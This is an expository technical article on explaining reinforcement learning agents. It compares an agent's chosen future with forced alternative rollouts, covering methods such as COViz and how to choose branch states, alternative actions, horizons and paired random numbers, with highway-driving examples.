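# Comparing a reinforcement learning agent's alternative futures to inspect its preferences

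## What is being compared, and what "preference" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A programmer writes the rule that determines the reward, but the agent's behavior develops through training, usually in a neural network that people can't simply read. One way to inspect the trained agent is to force it to take an action it would not have chosen, let it continue by itself, and compare what happens with what would have happened if it had made its own choice. The comparison shows what the agent gains and gives up by its choice.

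Suppose a simulated car stays in the rightmost lane of a four-lane highway, behind slower traffic. An experimenter returns the simulation to an earlier moment, makes the car steer left, and hands control back to the agent. The car drives at 22 metres per second in the original future, but in the new one it passes the traffic and drives at 27. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows such pairs in a single video. The agent's car is green, and a red rectangle starts out around it and moves away as the two paths diverge. A viewer can see that the agent could have driven five metres per second faster, but not why it didn't. Training may have rewarded the agent for keeping right, or the agent may tend to crash in the left lane.

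The two futures separate at the branch state. The action the agent picks there is the chosen action, and the one the experimenter forces instead is the alternative action. Each action starts a rollout, a simulated run of the agent for a fixed number of steps called the horizon, k. Amitai and colleagues used k = 7. Under the simulator's default settings, the agent makes one decision per second (Farama Foundation documentation), so seven steps last seven seconds.

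### States, actions and values

Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives a number for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. On the highway, the agent receives a small table of the positions and speeds of its own car and a few nearby ones, and it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for picking an action in each state.

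Reward that comes later counts for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks it once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives after seven steps' delay is worth 0.48 now. The state value V(s) is the discounted reward to expect from state s onward while the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and only then follows its policy. With E for the average over everything random:

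V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting from s

Q(s,a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting from s with first action a

Many agents, including the ones on this highway, learn an estimate of Q and take whichever action has the highest estimate.

Now cut the sum for Q after k steps. The first k rewards stay as they are. Every later term contains the factor γᵏ, and once that factor is taken outside, what remains is the discounted reward from the state sₖ onward, which is V(sₖ) by definition. So:

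Q(s,a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) ]

A rollout of k steps shows each of the first k rewards. The last term covers the reward the agent can expect after the rollout stops. If the car crashes and the run ends early, no rewards follow, so that term is zero. The identity is exact for a policy's true values, but a neural network's estimates only approximate those values and may not satisfy it.

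The opening example shows how much the last term can matter. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) gives the simulator's default reward for one step: minus 1 for a collision, plus 0.4 times the speed (on a scale where 20 metres per second counts as 0 and 30 as 1), plus 0.1 times the lane position (0 for the leftmost lane, 1 for the rightmost). Trailing in the right lane at 22 metres per second earns 0.18 a step, while driving at 27 one lane further left earns 0.35. Over seven steps with γ = 0.9, that comes to 0.94 against 1.81, so on the visible evidence the agent made a bad choice. Staying right can have the higher Q only if the state at the end of that future is worth at least 1.82 more than the state at the end of the other, or if some of the possible leftward runs, though not the one in the video, end in a crash. Either is plausible. When reward comes in steadily, 48 percent of its total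 discounted value falls after the seventh step if γ is 0.9, and 93 percent if γ is 0.99.

### Three drivers with known rewards

The simulator, HighwayEnv, has no destination. Reward depends only on the manner of driving, so quite different drivers can all be reasonable ones, and this makes it a convenient place to study preferences. Amitai and colleagues trained three agents on the same kinds of reward with different weights:

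| Reward for | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the right lane | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Changing lanes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Driving fast | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Colliding | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Each agent trained for 2,000 simulated drives of at most 80 steps. The reward for changing lanes departs from the simulator's default of zero. Amitai and colleagues describe Agent 1 in their discussion of results as preferring lane changes first and the right lane second, which contradicts their table. The description fits Agent 3, so the agent numbers were probably mixed up. The weights above come from the table.

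### Reward, behaviour and intent

The participants in that work had to judge which of two things, such as speed or lane changes, the agent "cares about more". That phrase could have at least three meanings. It could refer to the reward function used to train the agent. It could refer to a behavioural preference, meaning the outcomes the agent's choices regularly bring about when others are available. Or it could refer to intent, meaning the outcome the agent acts to achieve, as distinct from a side effect. People easily confuse these meanings because they coincide in well-behaved cases.

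They can differ even for Agent 1, whose heaviest weight by far is on the right lane. Suppose the right-lane reward falls off evenly across the four lanes, as in the simulator's default rule, and the agent gets the lane-change bonus only when it actually changes lanes. Ignoring speed and traffic, staying in the right lane earns 8 a step. Moving one lane left earns two thirds of 8 plus the bonus of 3, or 8.33, and moving back earns 11. Both moves earn more than staying, so the best policy weaves in and out of the right lane. If the right-lane reward is instead all-or-nothing, moving out earns only 3, the average over the two moves drops to 7, and staying is better. The same weights can therefore lead to opposite driving, so the weights alone don't determine what the agent will do.

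The collision weight of −3, which looks trivial beside 8, is also misleading because a crash ends the drive and with it all later reward. At γ = 0.9, an agent that would have earned 8 a step indefinitely loses 80 in discounted reward. A viewer who saw such an agent take great trouble to avoid other cars might wrongly conclude that its designers had punished crashes severely.

Behaviour and intent differ in a training run that Rachum and colleagues describe, which used the default reward. In the first million steps the agent learned to slow down and stick to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. Over the next three million it kept right more and more, and survival reached 0.85. Only after that did it learn to speed up, which caused some extra crashes but earned more than enough reward to make up for them. What the agent preferred at four million steps depends on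 what "preference" means. The training reward gives speed four times as much weight as the right lane, but the agent's behaviour was to keep right. Rachum and colleagues read both early habits as ways to avoid collisions, which would make the right lane a means to that aim. Their reading is plausible, since the collision term is the largest. But the rise in survival doesn't prove it, because the reward also includes a little for being in the right lane, and an agent that kept right for that reward would survive longer too.

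A behavioural preference is also a pattern across many choices. Rachum and colleagues insist that behaviour is a tendency that recurs across many episodes and comes in degrees. Their example is a music recommender that works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for one query in ten, which is odd only as a pattern because the song itself is fine. They define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a policy a number, higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In practice they compute it from the probabilities of actions, without running the simulator. Comparing futures adds the outcomes, which those probabilities leave out. But a single pair of futures is still a case study, and more pairs are needed to establish a preference.

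### Why compare at all

The case for explaining by contrast comes largely from outside computer science. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviewed work on explanation in philosophy and psychology and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another they had in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, saying that Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Contrastive answers are also usually easier to give. To explain why a program labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to point to the six legs, whereas a complete explanation would have to cite every cause of the label. Miller also cites two dissenters, Van Bouwel and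 Weber, who hold that some questions, typically those people ask from curiosity, have no hidden foil.

Lipton adds that fact and foil should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two rollouts from one branch state meet this condition about as well as any pair could, because their histories are identical up to that state. But comparing them directly answers "what if?" rather than "why?". Miller groups "what if?" with questions about how things happen, which can be answered by changing something and watching the result, and he regards "why?" as harder. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that their own method doesn't explicitly answer the "why" question and leaves the viewer to infer the agent's preferences from what it chose.

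Another way to build a contrast, easily confused with comparing futures, is to change the situation until the agent acts differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) does this for video games. Given a state and a different action, its image generator changes the state as little as possible to produce one in which the agent would take that action. In the paper's Pacman example, the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and it is unclear whether the ghost deters it or it has missed the path. With the ghost removed, the agent takes the short path, so the ghost was the reason. From this counterfactual state, the user learns which features of the situation the decision depends on, but not what would have followed had Pacman taken the short path with the ghost still there.

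Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, come closer to comparing futures because they run the environment forward. They object that two states can look alike and yet be many moves apart, or that no sequence of moves may connect them. Their program therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the agent would make the desired choice. It ranks sequences higher if they are short, if the agent's own policy would be likely to take them, and if they still end in the desired choice when the environment is partly random. But the simulated steps only lead to the result, which is again a state in which the agent would choose differently. Impossible states do occur in practice. When Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested GANterfactual-RL and RACCER on a simulated bike-sharing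 network, only 82 percent of the states from GANterfactual-RL respected constraints such as the capacity of a bike station, compared with 100 percent for RACCER. An alternative future can't contain impossible states, because the simulator produces every state in it.

In highway driving, a counterfactual state might show that the agent would change lanes if the next lane were empty, while an alternative future shows what happens when it changes lanes in the actual traffic.

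Saliency maps, a far more common tool, involve no alternative. They lay a heat map over the agent's input to mark the parts that most influenced its decision. Huber and colleagues cite earlier researchers who doubted that such maps faithfully represent an agent's internal reasoning, and studies in which ordinary users found them hard to understand. Even a perfectly faithful map would show only which cars on the road mattered to the decision, not where the decision led.

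Work on alternative futures is comparatively scarce. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers 238 papers directly within the field, up to 2024. Thirty-two of them produce saliency maps, five produce counterfactual states, and six compare an agent's sequence of states and actions with a counterfactual one. The last category is a little arbitrary, since Saulières puts COViz in a separate group of five works that explain an action by the sequence it leads to. Rachum and colleagues later pooled three surveys and counted 11 papers that explain particular trajectories, against 105 on single actions and 192 on whole policies. A few more papers on alternative futures have appeared since the 2024 cutoff. *TalkToAgent* (2025) generates futures in which the agent takes a different action at one moment, behaves more aggressively or cautiously, or follows another control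 strategy. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) tests whether departures from an agent's path turn out worse than the original in two standard control tasks, Acrobot and LunarLander.

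## Choosing the states and the alternative actions

A highway drive of 80 decisions contains 80 possible branch states, and in each one an experimenter could force any of the four actions the agent didn't choose. That makes 320 possible comparisons per drive, which is too many for a person to watch, so the experimenter has to choose which states and alternative actions to show. COViz runs one comparison in every state the agent visits and only then chooses which ones to show.

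### The COViz algorithm

The program takes a trained policy and six settings. In their studies, Amitai and colleagues used 200 simulated drives, a horizon of seven steps, the action with the second-highest Q as the alternative, a score called last-state importance for the ranking, four pairs of futures in the final summary, and a limit of five on the states that any two trajectories in the summary may share. The algorithm runs as follows:

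1. Create two empty lists, one for the drives and one for the alternative futures.
2. Start a drive.
3. In the current state, look up the action with the highest Q, which is the chosen action, and the one with the second-highest.
4. Take the second-best action, then let the policy pick every later action until the simulation has passed through seven new states. Save them as the alternative future.
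5. Reload the simulation at the state from step 3, take the chosen action, and add the state to the record of the drive.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the drive ends, and steps 2 to 5 until there are 200 drives.
7. Pair each alternative future with the stretch of the recorded drive that followed the same branch state. That stretch is the chosen future.
8. Score every pair, rank them, and keep the four best that respect the limit on shared states.

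The program forces only the first of the seven actions, and the agent chooses the other six. An 80-step drive, the longest that training allowed, needs 560 extra simulation steps. If all 200 drives lasted that long, the program would run 16,000 comparisons and show a viewer four of them, so what the viewer learns depends mostly on the ranking rule.

The limit on shared states still allows two pairs from almost the same moment, because two stretches of seven states that begin two steps apart share exactly five. Amir and Amir (2018) had a similar problem in *HIGHLIGHTS* when they made video summaries of an agent's Pacman games, and they left at least 50 states between clips. In a second version of their program, a new state can replace only the most similar state already in the summary, so a less important scene can stay if nothing else resembles it.

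### Gaps between action values

The simplest importance scores need no rollouts. Amir and Amir reasoned that a state matters if a wrong action there can cost a lot of future reward. Missing a highway exit means a long detour, while missing a turn in a city often costs almost nothing. Their score, an idea that Saulières traces to work by Clouse in 1996, is the gap between the best and the worst action:

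I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Amir and Amir warn that the score is sensitive to the number of possible actions. With more actions on offer, it is likelier that one of them is terrible, and a single terrible action is enough to produce a high score. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, used the gap between the best and the second-best action as their baseline. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtracted the average over all actions from the best. These variants can rank the same states differently, as two invented states with five actions each show:

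| | Action values | Best − worst | Best − second | Best − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7, 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.72 |
| State B | 10, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

In state A, a car might have an open road ahead and a truck alongside. Steering into the truck would be a disaster, and every other action would be fine. Ranking states by the gap in value between the best and worst actions would put A first, but comparing the best action with the second-best there would show two nearly equivalent futures. The score used to choose states therefore has to be based on the same alternative action that the comparison will show.

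Even a matching score failed when Amitai and colleagues tried it for COViz. In the states with the largest gaps, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that it did so straight after the forced action, and the two futures looked almost identical. Agent 1, with its weights of 8 for the right lane and 3 for a lane change, shows how. Suppose the right-lane reward is all-or-nothing and γ is 0.9. Staying right for two steps returns 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2. Leaving the lane and coming straight back returns 3 + 0.9 × 11 = 12.9. The gap is 2.3, but after two seconds the car is in the right lane in both futures. The more an agent loses by being off its path, the more reason it has to return, so a large gap can go with a video that shows very little difference. Amitai and colleagues note that this depends on the domain, since in some tasks a wrong step can't be undone.

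### Where the two futures end

Amitai and Amir had met the same trouble while comparing two different agents. Two agents may each rate the other's action as a poor choice, overtake a vehicle on opposite sides, and end up in the same place a few steps later. They decided to judge a branch state by where the two paths lead, and COViz adopted their score. With sₖ as the last state of the chosen future and s′ₖ as the last state of the alternative one:

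Im(s) = |V(sₖ) − V(s′ₖ)|

If the car returns to its old path, the two last states are nearly the same and the score is close to zero, so the dull pairs drop out. But the score also leaves out reward that the agent collects on the way. Applying the identity from the previous section to both actions and subtracting gives:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = E[ (r₁ − r′₁) + γ(r₂ − r′₂) + … + γᵏ⁻¹(rₖ − r′ₖ) ] + γᵏE[ V(sₖ) − V(s′ₖ) ]

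Last-state importance compares only the values of the two futures' final states. Amitai and colleagues describe it as the estimated loss from taking the alternative, but that is true only if both futures earn the same reward on the way, and then only up to the discount factor. If a car speeds ahead for six seconds and then gets stuck behind a line of trucks it would have reached anyway, it collects more reward for speed, but its last state is worth no more than if it had driven slowly, so the score is zero. For an agent whose heaviest weight is on speed, this would hide the kind of episode a viewer most needs to see.

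Another weakness is that pairs in which one car crashes are likely to rank near the top, because the state after a crash is worth zero, far less than ordinary driving. All three agents had the same collision penalty, so a summary full of avoided crashes would do little to tell them apart. The score is also an absolute value, so it is the same whether the agent's own choice led to the better outcome or the worse one.

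Adding the rewards back in would restore the full difference between action values, but it would also bring back the pairs of futures that rejoin after two seconds. It seems better to print the reward each car earned beside the video and, if the aim is a visible divergence, to rank the pairs only by the difference between their last states.

### Random states and the policy's own uncertainty

All of these scores depend on the agent's own value estimates, so they can miss important states when those estimates are wrong. Huang and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that hasn't learned that stopping at a red light is critical. The car would give similar values to stopping and driving on, and the small gap would keep the red light out of the summary. A viewer would notice the omission only if she thought to look for red lights.

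Random sampling of visited states avoids this dependence. It also lets an inspector estimate how often something happens, which a ranking does not. If the car gives up speed to keep right in 30 of 40 randomly drawn states, that is evidence of a habit, whereas four top-ranked states may be the only four of their kind. However, many random states are uneventful, and when Amitai and colleagues repeated their study with random states, the less informative ones were of little use to viewers. An inspector with enough time could use a ranking to find striking cases and a random sample to learn whether they are typical.

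Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The entropy of the policy's action distribution in a state is zero if the policy always picks the same action and reaches log 5, about 1.61, if five actions are equally likely. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its entropy is below a threshold, since the policy then puts most of its probability on a few actions. This works only if training encouraged the policy to act randomly where the action makes little difference. They used a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward, because ordinary training may produce a policy that is almost deterministic in every state. The highway agents always take the action with the highest Q, so their entropy is zero in every state and can't be used to rank states.

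Entropy also works directly for continuous actions such as steering angles, unlike the gap between action values. But Huang and colleagues found the value gap more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy without acting any differently. For example, if a simulator clips every steering command above some limit, a policy can spread its commands widely above that limit and still steer the same way each time.

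High entropy can be just as good a reason to branch. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a training method for agents that write software. The method looks for high-entropy decisions, multiplies the entropy by a factor that is larger for actions with lasting effects, so that editing a file counts for more than reading one, and branches at up to four decisions per run. Low-entropy states show which actions the agent strongly favors, but at a high-entropy state the agent could easily have acted differently. Comparing the two futures there may reveal a preference too weak to show elsewhere, or no preference at all.

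### Should every deviation turn out worse?

*Know your Trajectory* ranks whole trajectories instead of single states. Each state's score is the best-minus-worst gap times a second factor, and a trajectory's score is the average over its states. Of the factors it tries, which include one based on entropy, the most successful is V-Goal:

I(s) = [max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)] × |V(s) / V(s_goal)|

V-Goal is meant to give more weight to states close to the goal. The trajectories came from all stages of training, so some were good and some were poor. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, the top five by V-Goal earned 207 on average and took 319 steps, while the top five by the plain gap earned 117 and all hit the time limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing up past a line, the difference was small, at 68.8 steps against 70.0. The factor may even give less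 weight to states near the goal in Acrobot. The reported rewards there amount to minus 1 for every step except the last, so the true values are most negative far from the goal, and the ratio shrinks as the agent gets closer.

*Know your Trajectory* next takes the trajectory with the best outcome among the top-ranked ones. At each of its states, the method forbids the original action and lets the policy continue after a different one. The paper counts the explanation as successful if every deviation turns out worse. The trajectories picked with V-Goal met this standard in both tasks, but those picked with the plain gap did not, and the paper calls the resulting explanation confusing or incorrect.

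Part of this result comes from the selection, because a trajectory picked for its unusually good outcome tends to beat its neighbours even if some of that outcome was luck. The test also covers only one trajectory per score in each task.

Excluding states where an alternative action does better makes sense for explaining a good agent. No deviation from an optimal policy can raise the expected reward, so a path with better alternatives is a poor example of the agent's behavior. But when inspecting an agent that may be flawed, excluding these states would discard its mistakes. If taking the alternative action and then following the agent's own policy earns more on average than taking the chosen action, then Q(s,a′) is greater than Q(s,a), and changing that one choice would improve the policy. A single better rollout is not enough to show this, because it may be luck.

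*Know your Trajectory* also acknowledges that its ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, because nearly all of that agent's trajectories are of similar quality. It proposes looking for the few critical states within one trajectory instead, which again requires choosing among the scores above.

### Which action to force

COViz uses the second-best action because Amitai and colleagues assume that it is the agent's most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. But it can also be the least interesting, as in state A from the table, where it leads to almost the same result as the best action, while the worst action leads into the truck. The worst action shows what the agent is avoiding, but if it is absurd, users learn little from it about how the agent weighs reasonable options.

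A user can also name the alternative action, so that the agent's choice is compared with the one the user has in mind. Amitai and colleagues mention both the worst action and a user's choice as possible settings for COViz, but leave them to future work. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* draws the alternative at random from the policy's probabilities, excluding the action the agent took. Repeated draws would show the range of other actions the agent might plausibly have taken.

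Another policy can also supply the alternative action. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, proposes comparing an agent's policy with a baseline policy at decision points that a program selects. *D'BEAST* (2026) studies driving agents that learn from logged experience, and takes both the branch state and the action from a policy that fails. This policy learns from the same log as the full agent, but with the bad experiences or their penalties removed. When the full agent reaches its goal and the other policy doesn't, the method looks at the failing policy's last ten decisions, which span two seconds, and selects the latest one at which the full agent would have acted differently. It then searches the log for the experiences responsible rather than comparing futures, but the same way of selecting states would work for rollouts. The latest disagreement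 before a failure may come too late for either action to prevent it, though.

An agent can often easily undo a single forced action, whatever the action's source. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence instead, such as two lane changes in a row. Deviate and Continue, a method in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), also departs from the original path before the policy resumes. Forcing more actions gives the futures more chance to diverge, but the agent then chooses less of the alternative future. If an experimenter forces three of seven steps, the agent chooses only four, and it may choose them in states unlike any it met in training.

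People also ask about ways of choosing actions that a fixed sequence can't represent. *TalkToAgent* lets a user ask what would have happened under a simple on-off controller, which switches between two settings like a thermostat. The comparison shows whether the learned policy performs well enough to justify its complexity. But it doesn't show what the agent would do after a deviation, because the on-off controller chooses every action in the alternative future.

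### Building a policy from a question

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose a middle way between forcing actions and replacing the policy. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while it avoids traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the question into a bonus for the actions the user named and adds it to the agent's action values:

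Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Q_t is what the agent learned and Q_I comes from the question. The agent picks actions from the sum Q_f in its usual way. To obtain Q_I, the program simulates the agent from the current state s_t and gives a reward whenever it takes a queried action a_f in place of its own action a_t. With the discount factor written as γ to match the notation here, the reward in simulated state s_i is:

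R_I(s_i,a_f) = (γ_f/γ) · w(s_i,s_t) · [R(s_i,a_f) − R(s_i,a_t)] · (1 + ε)

w(s_i,s_t) = exp(−(d(s_i,s_t)/σ)²)

The weight w reduces the question's influence as the distance d from the state the user asked about grows. It is 1 in that state, 0.37 at distance σ, 0.02 at 2σ, and nearly zero at 3σ, which is why van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps. By then the agent should be back to its learned policy. ε sets the margin by which the queried action should be preferred, and the discount factor γ_f sets how far into the future Q_I counts rewards. With γ_f at zero, the agent is supposed to take the queried action at every step near the starting state. With γ_f near one, it may do something else first if that allows more queried actions later.

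The formula as printed can't do all of this. When the queried action earns less immediately than the agent's own, the bracket is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty. Setting γ_f to zero makes the entire bonus zero. One repair that fits the stated aim is to drop the ratio and put the agent's value gap, Q_t(s_i,a_t) − Q_t(s_i,a_f), in the bracket. Suppose "up" is worth 10 and "right" is worth 7, here and in the states nearby. With ε = 0.1, the bonus at the start is 3.3, which raises "right" to 10.3, so the agent chooses it over "up". But the bonus falls below the gap of 3 at a distance of only 0.31σ, and the agent switches back. With ε = 1, it keeps choosing "right" as far as 0.83σ. So σ and ε together set the length of the detour. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action ends the detour abruptly, even though the weight fades smoothly.

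Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for not forcing the actions. The agent can depart from the actions the user asked about when that serves it better, and the simulation still uses the agent's own way of selecting actions. The drawback is that the resulting route is neither the one the original agent would take nor exactly the one the user asked about. If the altered agent walks through the forest, the original agent may still dislike the forest, but not enough to outweigh the bonus. In their pilot survey, 82 people compared sample explanations for the grid and tended to prefer ones about whole policies to ones about single actions. The survey didn't test the construction of Q_f, and van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid.

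### When actions are continuous

"Second-best" has no clear meaning when an agent can choose any action within a range, such as an insulin pump's dose or a rocket engine's throttle. If the best dose is 1 unit and values change smoothly, 1.01 units is almost as good, 1.001 is better, and there is always a better alternative even closer to 1. Comparing the best dose with one of these near-identical doses would show little about the agent's preferences.

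One way out is to divide the range into steps, as Huang and colleagues suggest for computing their value gap, and to compare the best step with the others. The result then depends on how coarse the steps are. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, give up on ranking single actions and search for the smallest change to a whole sequence of actions that would have earned more. They measure the change as the sum, over all steps, of

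|a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where a is the original action, a′ is the new one, and the small number δ prevents division by zero. The measure is relative, so doubling a tiny dose counts for much more than adding the same amount to a large one. The search trains a new policy to maximise the total reward minus λ times this distance. In their example, one hour of simulated diabetes treatment earned 12.8, and a sequence at distance 1.13 earned 13.7. A user can also fix what happens in certain states, for instance that the patient always gets 0.03 units when blood glucose is below 100.

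In LunarLander with a single gravity setting, Dong and colleagues' method found a better sequence for 81 percent of the test trajectories. Their baseline, which reran the original policy from the same state, did so for 61 percent, since only one of several attempts had to beat the original. Better futures are therefore easy to find without a better policy, and an inspector has to compare averages over many runs before calling the original actions a mistake. *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong's account on AIhub, adds that the method applies the distance penalty only at the end of a trajectory, which may give training too little guidance over long horizons.

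The search also differs from COViz because the new policy makes every choice in the alternative future, and that future must be better by definition. The search can show a doctor how the treatment might have gone better, but not what the agent would have done after one different dose or what it was avoiding.

### States the agent seldom reaches

Every method so far starts from states that some policy visits while doing its task. A well-trained agent may take nearly the same route every time, in which case its recorded runs contain no evidence about the rest of the environment. To reach more of it, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, run the agent, pause it at a random moment, and let an exploring policy steer for a fixed number of steps towards places the agent rarely sees. They then hand back control and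 record what the agent does. The exploring policy can only lead to reachable states, whereas placing the agent directly in a random state, though simpler, might create a situation that could never arise.

They tested this in a small grid of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room and usually failed when it started in an unfamiliar one. The exploring policy was hand-written and could reach every part of the grid evenly, which is much harder to arrange in a complex environment. Participants watched ten clips, then tried to pick which of three videos showed the agent's behaviour in the unfamiliar room. Those who had seen clips from the explored states were right 36 percent of the time, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Those who had seen random clips from the usual starting room were right only 4 percent of the time, and those who had seen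 clips from low-entropy states were right 15 percent of the time. Neither of these last two sets of clips showed the unfamiliar room, so they probably led people to expect success there as well. Each group had only ten participants, and the groups didn't differ significantly in a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed.

Frost and colleagues expect the method to help when the agent will later start from a different reachable state, or when the environment changes in only a few places, but not if the physics changes everywhere. They show only one future per state, but a comparison requires two. An experimenter can produce the second by using the state where the exploring policy stops as the branch state and forcing an alternative action there.

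### Which choice suits which question

| Question | Branch states | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent usually give up, and for what? | Random sample of visited states | Second-best action |
| Where does one choice change the course of events? | Highest last-state importance | Second-best action, or several forced steps |
| What is the agent avoiding? | Largest gap between best and worst action | Worst action |
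| Why didn't it do what I expected? | The state the user asks about | The user's action, or a policy built from the question |
| Where could it have done better? | Random sample, or every state on a path | Each other action in turn; for continuous actions, the nearest better sequence |
| How does it choose off its usual route? | States an exploring policy has reached | Second-best or user-named action |

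## Running the two futures under equal conditions

Once the experimenter has a branch state and an alternative action, the two futures should start identically except for the first action. Otherwise, a difference between them could have another cause, such as a truck that brakes in only one run.

### What to save at the branch state

The table of positions and speeds that the highway agent receives isn't enough to restart the simulation, because it covers only a few nearby cars. The saved state has to include every vehicle and bookkeeping such as the number of steps left before the drive ends. Other drivers may also have hidden variables that must be saved, such as a target speed, a lane change in progress, or a timer that prevents two lane changes in a row. If the program restores a car's position but resets its timer, the car may cut in one second earlier in one future, and a viewer would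 wrongly blame the agent's action.

The agent can have hidden variables too. Some policies use only the current observation, but others take the last few video frames as input or have a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. If such a policy restarts with an empty memory, it may act differently on an identical road. Both futures should therefore start with the memory the agent had at the branch state. If the policy also takes its own previous action as input, it should receive the forced action in the alternative future.

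Both futures also need the same random numbers. A computer's random numbers come from a generator, which computes each number from an internal state, so restoring that state reproduces the sequence. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes this procedure for simulated robot arms, cloning the simulator at selected states and running the alternative actions with the same initial state and the same random seed, the number that starts the generator. If both futures are given the same new seed, their random numbers match each other but not those of the original drive. A program like COViz, which uses the recorded drive as the chosen future, therefore has to restore the generator exactly as it was at the branch state.

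Two futures can receive different random events even if both start from the same restored generator state. Suppose the simulator draws one random number for each car that might change lanes. If the agent's move to the left gives one more car a reason to change, that car takes the number intended for the next one, and every later draw shifts by one place. Giving each source of chance its own stream, indexed by time step, prevents this. A particular truck then gets the same number at step seven in both futures, regardless of what the other cars do.

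A simple test catches many of these mistakes. The experimenter restores the branch state, forces the action the agent originally chose, and compares the result with the recorded drive. The two should match exactly. If they don't, the saved state is incomplete or some part of the program isn't reproducible.

### How far to run

A short horizon can end before the action has any visible effect. A car that pulls out from behind a truck may need several seconds to pass it, so a two-step rollout would show little more than a car in a different lane. In a long rollout of 50 steps, the experimenter forces the first action and the agent chooses the other 49, so a crash at step 40 may have little to do with the forced action. Those later choices do count towards the action value, but a viewer may attribute to the first action something that a later decision or luck caused.

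Longer runs are also noisier. Suppose the reward at every step of each future includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two totals after k steps then has a standard deviation of √(2k), which is about 3.7 after seven steps and 10 after fifty. If the forced action has its whole effect in the first five steps, the later steps add only noise to the comparison.

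It therefore makes sense to run both simulations longer than seems necessary and record the difference between them at every step, to see whether a gain at seven steps is still there at twenty. With shared randomness, the experimenter can stop if the two simulations reach exactly the same state, with the same policy memory and the same random numbers still to come, because they will be identical from then on.

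### How many pairs to run

Let X be the total reward in the chosen future and Y the total in the alternative one. Both vary from run to run, and the variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X,Y)

The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is positive if the two totals tend to be high together and low together. Suppose each total has a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. If the runs are independent, the covariance is zero and the difference between the totals has a variance of 200. The standard error of the average difference over n pairs is √(200/n), so reducing it to 1 takes 200 pairs.

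Now suppose both futures in each pair use the same random numbers, a technique statisticians call common random numbers, and this gives a correlation of 0.9. The covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90, the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 180 = 20, and 20 pairs are enough. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, when the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

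Using the same random numbers in both futures works best when most of the variation comes from circumstances that affect both alike, such as heavy traffic. As the futures drift apart, the same numbers may affect them differently, and the correlation tends to fall. It can become negative, for instance if a truck's lane change blocks the car in one future and clears its path in the other. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the requirement to 300 pairs. The experimenter can estimate how many pairs are needed from the spread of the paired differences.

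Pairing doesn't change the average difference, but it does affect how precisely we can estimate it from a given number of runs. All 20 pairs start from the same branch state, so they show what happens from that state but not whether the agent behaves similarly elsewhere.

### What tends to happen, and what would have happened

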